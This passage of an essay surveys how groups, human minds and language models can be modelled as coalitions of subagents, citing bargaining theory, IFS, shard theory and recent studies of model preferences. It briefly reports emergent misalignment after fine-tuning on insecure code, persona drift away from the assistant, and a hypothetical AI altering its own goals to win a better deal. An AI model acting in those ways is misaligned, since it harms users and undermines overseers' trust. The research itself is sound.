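| Utility for | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
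| Alice | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Bob | 1 | 4 | 20 |

If California weren't possible, they would choose Boston, since 2 × 4 = 8 is more than 3 × 1 = 3. But suppose they will go to California if they can and must choose a fallback in case they can't. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 and Bob expects 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 16.2, for a product of 35.6. With Boston, they expect 2 and 16.8, for a product of 33.6. They choose Atlanta because Bob already does so well if the offer comes.

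No one could exploit the couple by waiting until the offer falls through and then charging them a penny to switch to Boston, because they would refuse and follow the plan they made at the start. But a single utility function could also describe the couple if it scored "Atlanta after losing the job offer" differently from "Atlanta when there was never an offer". This resembles Ngo's point that a traveler who goes in a circle may have wanted a round trip.

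Both might also prefer Boston to Atlanta if Bob could make Alice a side payment for moving there. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* makes this point about two people dividing tokens that one of them values much more than the other does. Nash bargaining over the tokens alone gives each person some, but both would be better off if the one who values them more took them all and paid the other.

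For any fixed set of options that includes lotteries, some weighted sum of the members' utilities ranks the Nash choice at least as high as every alternative. Unlike the weights in Harsanyi's rule, these weights depend on which options are available. Having California as an option increases Alice's weight in the choice between Atlanta and Boston, which could not happen if the couple had a single utility function over cities.

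### Votes that contradict each other

Adding or multiplying utilities requires the members to put numbers on their preferences. Many groups vote instead, and voting can leave a group with inconsistent beliefs. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) discusses a court that must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
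|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The defendant therefore loses if the judges vote only on the premises but wins if they vote only on the conclusion. In another example, three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Separate majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work, and that they can afford it. Yet all three, not just a majority, oppose buying it, because each rejects one of the premises.

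List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure accepts any combination of rational individual judgments, gives every member the same influence and treats every proposition by the same rule. It can't guarantee that the group's judgments will be complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them. To reason like a single agent, a group must therefore give up one of the conditions on the procedure, for example by letting its votes on the premises override its vote on the conclusion.

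### Ngo's coalitional agency

Ngo wants a theory of agents made of subagents, which cooperate, compete, and may have subagents of their own. He asks what kind of coalition a group of expected-utility maximizers would form if they couldn't simply trust each other. A coalition that maximized a weighted sum of its members' utilities would have two problems. Members might lie about their utilities to get more of what they want. And if they tossed a coin to decide whose goals the coalition would pursue, the loser would have a strong reason to back out.

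He proposes that they should instead look for a decision procedure that is incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. A familiar example is letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. The members would bargain over the procedure and not over outcomes, because they can't foresee every decision they will face. Ngo suggests different procedures for different tasks:

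- **Prediction markets for beliefs.** Subagents buy shares in claims that they think are underpriced and sell shares in claims that they think are overpriced. Those that predict well gain wealth and influence.
- **Auctions for actions.** A complicated plan works only if one subagent controls all of its steps, so subagents bid for the right to carry out their plans.
- **Voting for values.** No later observation shows which values were right, so there is nothing for a market to pay out on.

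He favors deciding votes by choosing a ballot at random. Suppose two subagents each have half the votes, and each values its own favorite at 1 and the other's at 0. Voting for their favorites gives each an expected utility of 0.5. If both value a compromise at 0.7, they gain by agreeing to vote for it. But each also has a reason to start from an extreme position, so that the other will concede more.

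The idea for the auction comes from *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). An agent faces a series of decisions and has many hypotheses about how to act. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises, between 0 and 1. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 and receives 0.5 loses 0.4 every time it wins, and since it can't bid more than it has, it soon stops winning. Small allowances let hypotheses that are low on money bid again. Each hypothesis's allowances add up to infinity over time, but the total paid to all hypotheses per round shrinks toward zero.

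Such an agent doesn't have to calculate everything that follows from what it knows. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a payment and a bet that pays 1 if some remote binary digit of π is 1. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, it learns to take payments above 0.5 and to bet when the payment is lower. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that if one option always guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify that option, the agent will average at least that much in the long run. This protects it against money pumps, although it may lose money while learning.

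But the hypotheses all compete for the same reward and disagree only about how to get it. So the theorems support using auctions to choose between plans, but they don't show how to merge agents with different goals. Ngo's proposal uses votes to do that, and he has no comparable theorem for them.

Ngo's central conjecture is that maximizers who bargained over decision procedures would often settle on something like his combination. One could then treat the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and its vote results as its goals. He takes Critch's theorem as some support, since Critch's players also gain influence by predicting well. He calls the work vague and tentative, and so far it is more a research program than a theory.

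### Is every efficient merger a maximizer?

One reader objected that two agents who merge, Alice and Bob, should want a Pareto-optimal result, since otherwise some other merger would be better for both, and that every such merger produces a utility maximizer. If each possible merger is a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, the points form a convex shape, because the agents can randomize between mergers. A straight line can therefore touch the shape at any Pareto-optimal point without cutting through it, and its slope gives the weights for a weighted sum of their expected utilities that this point maximizes. The merged agent can maximize that sum if the edge is curved there, but if the edge is flat, Alice and Bob may need a coin toss to decide which maximizer to become.

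Ngo replied that agents often can't reach the edge. Suppose a married couple divides up decisions, and each spouse sometimes has to act before they can talk. Their choices will sometimes conflict, which is inefficient. They could avoid this by letting one spouse decide everything while taking the other's wishes into account, but the other would have no guarantee that their wishes would continue to count. Ngo says countries accept the inefficiency of democratic competition for the same reason.

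Another reader suggested that two AI systems that don't trust each other could jointly supervise the construction of a new machine, check that it runs a program they both accept, and hand over their resources to it. Ngo answered that this works if each system's utility function is written out in its code, but not if the system is a neural network that nobody can interpret. A system could also change its own goals before the merger to get a better deal, for example by making itself furious whenever it gets less cake. The reader replied that advanced systems might learn to reveal their internal workings verifiably.

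The objection is correct if the agents can build any merger they like and rely on it afterward. Ngo's reply is about agents that can't, for whom the best available arrangement may well leave power divided among several of them. Which case applies depends on how well agents can inspect and bind each other, and neither Harsanyi's theorem nor Critch's addresses that.

### Agents made of agents

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit lists requirements for a mathematical theory of agents made up of other agents. First, it should describe the whole and its parts as the same type of object. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract fails this test, because a contract is not an agent. Second, it should be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between levels or a company that gains agency at the expense of its employees. Third, its objects should have something like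 goals and beliefs. Kulveit would also like the theory to express what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He doesn't offer a theory that meets these requirements.

A reviewer of *Hierarchical Agency* proposed a test of whether a group has an intention of its own. A choice counts as intentional if, for some beliefs and some utility function, it is better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, tails or a coin toss, and both choose the toss. Each player's choice can be intentional, since a player may believe that the other would outguess any fixed choice. But the pair's joint choice can't be, because it produces four equally likely results, and under any utility function at least one of them is at least as good as the average of all four. If the two players instead choose heads and tails outright, the pair can have a collective intention.

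*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) meets Kulveit's first requirement by treating every agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. An agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it assigns to that outcome, so it prefers outcomes it considers more likely. Agents are combined by taking a weighted average of these logarithms and converting the result back into probabilities. This method, called logarithmic pooling, produces another agent of the same type. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the pool's probabilities than under its own.

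Suppose two members give three outcomes the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and (0.90, 0.03, 0.07). With equal weights, we multiply the two probabilities for each outcome, take the square root and rescale the results to add up to 1, which gives a pool of about (0.908, 0.046, 0.046). Each member's expected log score rises from about −0.386 to −0.381, so both benefit. If we instead average the probabilities, we get (0.90, 0.05, 0.05), and both members' scores fall to about −0.403.

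Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit one member without harming another. Logarithmic pooling can benefit everyone, but only if there are at least three outcomes. With two outcomes and two members who disagree, the pool's probability for the first outcome lies between theirs. The member with the higher probability gains from the decrease only if its own probability is below one half, and the other gains from the increase only if its own is above one half. They can't both gain, because the higher probability can't be below one half while the lower one is above it.

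For some sets of members, no choice of weights lets everyone benefit. Even when an agent gains by joining a pool, its own subagents may lose.

These agents aren't maximizers in the usual sense. In the example, each member would get its best possible score, about −0.105, if the first outcome were certain. The pool helps both members because it makes that outcome slightly more likely. A member that could choose the outcome would always choose the first and would not need a partner.

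Lee and colleagues also use the framework to model opposed personas in a language model. "Luigi" is a helpful persona and "Waluigi" is an opposing one. If training gives Luigi more weight but keeps the model's overall probabilities close to what they were, something must cancel most of Luigi's effect. The model must reduce the weight of other personas that agree with Luigi or give more weight to Waluigi. A second theorem shows that, when the model may change only by a limited amount, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces the probability of bad outcomes more, to a first approximation, than only strengthening Luigi. Both results assume that the model stays close to its starting point, and they are theorems about distributions, not experiments on trained models.

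Subagents of this kind are also easy to find. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of two different distributions, or of any larger number. For an agent with probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), we can choose almost any first subagent, say (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and calculate a second, about (0.66, 0.24, 0.11), that combines with it to give the original. So being able to divide an agent's probabilities in this way doesn't show that it contains those subagents, or any at all. The paper acknowledges that the components need not correspond to any circuit or persona inside a trained model.

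## Are human minds and trained AI systems coalitions inside?

Almost any agent can be described as a set of subagents, so evidence that the subagents are real has to come from how the mind or machine works. In 2019 the writer Kaj Sotala began "Multiagent Models of Mind", an essay series that describes the human mind as a collection of subagents.

### Procrastination as disagreement

*Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* explains Sotala's theory with an imaginary robot. The robot's subsystems compete for a "global workspace", which holds one item at a time and makes it available to all of them. According to one theory in neuroscience, the brain has such a workspace, and a person is conscious of roughly what it contains. At each step, the subsystems vote for thoughts, feelings or intentions, and one is chosen at random to enter the workspace, with a probability proportional to its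 votes. An intention leads to action only if it stays in the workspace for several steps.

After a catastrophe, the robot learns to fear whatever resembles it. Subsystems called managers then learn what triggers the fear and steer the robot away from it. Thinking about a danger can also trigger the fear, so managers block such thoughts too. If the fear starts anyway, other subsystems called firefighters look for something to drown it out.

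Suppose a student needs to start an essay, but a teacher once humiliated him over his writing. The intention to start has eight of ten votes and must win three draws in a row, which has a probability of 0.8³, or 51 percent. If a manager adds ten votes for reading the news, the probability falls to 0.4³, or 6 percent. The student can't see where the votes came from, so he may conclude that he is just easily distracted.

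In *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans*, Sotala applies the model to akrasia, or acting against one's better judgment. He keeps checking his phone when bored, although he thinks he has better ideas when he lets his mind wander. By his account, only some of his subsystems expect stopping to be an improvement. He has often found something interesting on the phone, and the benefits of leaving it alone are less certain.

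Sotala borrows a model of the basal ganglia, a group of brain structures involved in choosing actions. In this model, brain systems send bids for different actions, strong bids suppress weaker ones, and bids about urgent matters such as survival get extra weight. He points out that this amounts to a rough expected-utility calculation, so a mind made of competing parts could often choose as a single maximizer would.

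In a related account, the philosopher Jeff Sebo argues in *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) that people can rationally do what they think is best for "part of me" while acting against what they think is best for "me". His argument requires only that people have somewhat different beliefs and desires in different situations.

### How good is the evidence for parts of the mind?

Sotala's model has several precedents, including *The Society of Mind* (1986) by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. Minsky describes keeping himself awake to work on a problem by imagining that a rival was about to solve it. He says his agency for Work used Anger to hold off Sleep because it couldn't switch Sleep off directly. He argues that direct control would be fatal, since an animal that could switch off its hunger would starve. This is a good argument for checks and balances in a mind, but it rests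 on introspection and reasoning about design, not experiments.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains self-control as bargaining between a person's present and future interests. He started from experiments on delayed rewards. Suppose a person values a reward at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. She would choose $50 now over $100 in three days, because they are worth 50 and 25 to her. If both payments were ten days further away, they would be worth about 4.5 and 7.1, and she would plan to wait for the $100. Experiments on both animals and people support such reversals well, but the bargaining is an interpretation, because a single agent with this discounting formula would also reverse its choices.

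Managers and firefighters come from Internal Family Systems (IFS), a psychotherapy that Richard Schwartz developed in the 1980s. Sotala found it useful but warned that it had little peer-reviewed support. The evidence has grown slowly since then. *A pilot study of an online group-based Internal Family Systems intervention* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2025) tested an online group version on ten adults with post-traumatic stress disorder and addiction, without a control group. *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems* (Ally, Tobiasz-Veltz and colleagues, 2026) studied 30 patients and still described the evidence that the group version works as preliminary. Even a large, successful trial wouldn't show that patients have inner managers, since a therapy can work for reasons other than the ones its founder gave.

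Experiments better support a simpler division between habits and goal-directed control. With enough training, animals shift from choosing actions for their results to responding automatically. Rats under chronic stress keep responding even when the reward has lost its value. But a habit needs no beliefs or goals, so one critic of Sotala argues that conflicting motor programs explain akrasia without any inner agents. Sotala allows that "parts" may be sets of beliefs that a single system consults one at a time, rather than real subagents, but he didn't know how to test which they are.

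### Shards and a mouse in a maze

*Willpower, Human and Machine* suggests that AI systems could also have weakness of will. A system in training might first learn reflexes and only later develop a planner, which would then have to override them.

In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory, which makes a broader claim about people and AI systems that learn by reinforcement. They claim that when an action leads to a reward, learning strengthens whatever computations produced the action in that situation. A baby who gets juice after grabbing a pouch becomes more likely to grab pouches it can see. Later it learns to look for juice, and eventually to plan how to get it. Pope and Turner call the resulting influences on its decisions shards. A juice shard is active when juice seems available and has little effect at other times. Shards need not be agents, since a shard can be as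 simple as a reflex.

In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and colleagues looked for something similar in a small neural network that steered a mouse through mazes. Other researchers had trained it with the cheese always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and it was more likely to go to cheese that was close by.

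The researchers found eleven channels inside the network that tracked the position of the cheese. They could sometimes send the mouse to a square of their choice by editing one of these channels. They also measured how the network's activity differed with and without cheese in the maze, then subtracted that difference from its activity. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. So researchers could partly separate at least two influences on the network's behavior. The experiment didn't show that either influence had beliefs or made plans.

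Turner and others soon applied the same kind of subtraction to language models. They changed the tone of GPT-2's writing by adding the difference between its internal activity for the prompts "Love" and "Hate". In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues found similar directions for traits such as flattery and malice. These methods can identify and adjust a trait, but they haven't divided a large model into competing shards.

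### Many characters or one?

In "Simulators" (2022), the pseudonymous writer Janus argues that a language model trained only to predict text is neither a single agent nor a coalition. To predict text by many kinds of people, the model must be able to continue a story in any of their voices. The prompt determines which characters appear. Janus compares the model to the laws of physics, which govern everything people do without sharing anyone's goals. The model can produce a chess player who wants to win, even though it was scored only on how well it predicted text. The characters don't have to vote or bargain, since the model can produce one without the others.

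Companies then train these models to act as helpful assistants. This seems to give a model a default character without removing the others. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Christina Lu and colleagues recorded the activity of several open models as they played many characters. The characters differed mainly in how much they resembled the usual assistant. Pushing a model's activity away from the assistant made it more likely to identify as someone else. Models also drifted in that direction on their own in some conversations, such as those with emotionally vulnerable users.

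A little more training can also change the character. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to about a fifth of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

The default character is quite stable in ordinary use, though, and rather similar across companies. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to write 20 essays each on anything they liked. Another model labeled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common subjects. The models had less in common when they got free time with a web browser and other tools. Some drew fractals, and GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

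### Does one utility function fit a model's choices?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a set of 500, such as getting a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

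Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and the variances add up to 1, the model should choose the better outcome 84 percent of the time. The fitted utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25 percent that coin tosses would produce. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at its expected utility.

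These results are strong evidence of order in the models' answers, but they don't establish completeness. A model that had to answer "A" or "B" could not report a preferential gap. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a decisive answer might be an arbitrary choice between options the model can't rank. They also found that GPT-4o discounts delayed money much as Ainslie's subjects do, so even a model whose choices mostly fit one utility function can make plans it would later reverse.

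In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether improving an option makes a model more likely to choose it. For example, a model that prefers a treaty protecting whales over a new museum should also prefer a stronger treaty over the museum. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, from least to most desirable, and compared every version with 30 other statements. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the statement never fell as the versions became more desirable.

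| Comparisons passed | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

Reasoning helped all four models, but GPT-5.4 did worse than the smaller GPT-5.4-Mini. When these models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they chose the better one at least 95 percent of the time, so the failures were not due to confusion about which version was better. A model could therefore prefer the stronger treaty to the weaker treaty, the weaker treaty to the museum, and the museum to the stronger treaty.

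The test is strict, however, because each rate comes from only 20 answers and a single changed answer can cause a failure. A model with a 95 percent chance of avoiding a drop at each of the six steps would pass only about 74 percent of the comparisons (0.95⁶). Cycles among three unrelated outcomes are easier to avoid, since the outcomes often differ greatly in value. This probably explains much of the contrast with Mazeika and colleagues' results. A model with a preferential gap that chose at random would also fail often, but this can't explain most of the failures, because Ajayi and colleagues report that models usually chose one side almost every time.

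### Preferences in choices and in work

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted utility functions to the choices of seven models, and the functions predicted an average of 94.4 percent of the choices left out of the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, where winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low.

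Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work the models did for the high-ranked outcome 51.2 percent of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could do better. When the researchers added an instruction to make a strong effort, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8 percent of the time.

So a utility function can predict a model's answers about outcomes without predicting how well the model will work to bring them about. The models may not have believed the prize was real, or their training may have taught them to do good work whatever the prize. But consequences did sometimes matter. When winning would fund something harmful, the judges preferred the resulting work to work done with no such prize only 40.5 percent of the time.

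Wang and colleagues gave models choices with more immediate results by making each model start the task it chose. More capable models were more averse to tedious tasks, such as sorting words, and had fewer cycles in their preferences. For questions from Quora, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67.

Part of this trend came from weaker models that tended to pick options based on their position. Without the most biased models, the correlation was −0.60 for the Quora questions. For professional tasks it was only −0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. The two results are compatible because these models chose what to do, while Zhou and Ackerman measured how well models did assigned tasks.

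### When averaging creates a ranking

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the coalition model almost directly in *Do large language models rank moral values?* They asked five models, with reasoning off, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, which differed in the severity of the violations and the order of the options. The majority choices fit one ranking in 36 of the 60 sets, but the model followed a ranking at least 90 percent of the time in only eight sets.

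The researchers also checked whether the choices could come from a mixture of rankings, with one drawn at random for each answer. A coalition would behave this way if it let a randomly chosen member make each decision. Only 13 of the 60 sets fit such a mixture.

A model's majority choices can fit a single ranking even when its choice percentages don't fit any mixture of rankings. Suppose a model judges X worse than Y 90 percent of the time, Y worse than Z 90 percent of the time, and X worse than Z 55 percent of the time. The majorities fit a ranking of X, Y, Z from worst to best. But if 90 percent of the rankings in a mixture put X as worse than Y and 90 percent put Y as worse than Z, at least 80 percent must put X as worse than Z. The poor fit to a mixture counts against coalitions that pick a member at random, but not against those whose members bargain or have vetoes.

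Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking or the violations of it in 26 of 30 cases. Yet when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models seemed to have a clear moral ranking. For three of these four, that ranking didn't match the ranking from any individual set. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so a model that always chose the first option would have looked indifferent in their data. Their utilities describe a model's average tendencies, which can be more orderly than its answers to any one version of the questions.

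### Are a model's mistakes consistent?

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied errors instead of preferences. They asked whether capable systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They split a model's error into squared bias, which measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which measures how much its answers differ from each other. "Error-incoherence" is the variance divided by the total error.

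Suppose the correct answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9, so its error-incoherence is 1. Both have an average squared error of 9.

The researchers gave models from 2025 the same questions and programming tasks many times. Error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Model size had mixed effects. In one family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions but somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest ones. The researchers concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

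*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that this measure has little to do with whether a system pursues goals coherently. A nearly perfect system could have a high score if its few errors were random, and a broken one that always gave the same answer would score 0. One of the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that "coherence" had been a confusing word for the consistency of errors across repeated attempts, and that parts of the text overstated what the results meant for AI safety. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

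The finding that longer reasoning was linked to less consistent answers held up better, but its cause is unclear. Harder questions take more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question, and the long ones were still less consistent. Another critic suggested that, in any model, a long chain of reasoning can plausibly lead to more of the possible answers than a short one can.

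### What choices can't reveal

The consistency of an agent's choices doesn't show whether it has subagents. A coalition can act like a single maximizer, and a program that always picks the first option makes inconsistent choices when the options are reordered, even though it has no parts with goals.

Looking inside a model can help show whether it is a coalition, but only if the method separates the model's parts. Mazeika and colleagues trained simple formulas to predict a model's utilities from its internal activity. In larger models, these formulas predicted choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. This suggests that the models represent how good an outcome is overall, but that representation could come from one process or from several that disagree. The maze researchers learned more about their network's structure because they could remove the cheese's influence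 and watch the mouse go to the corner.
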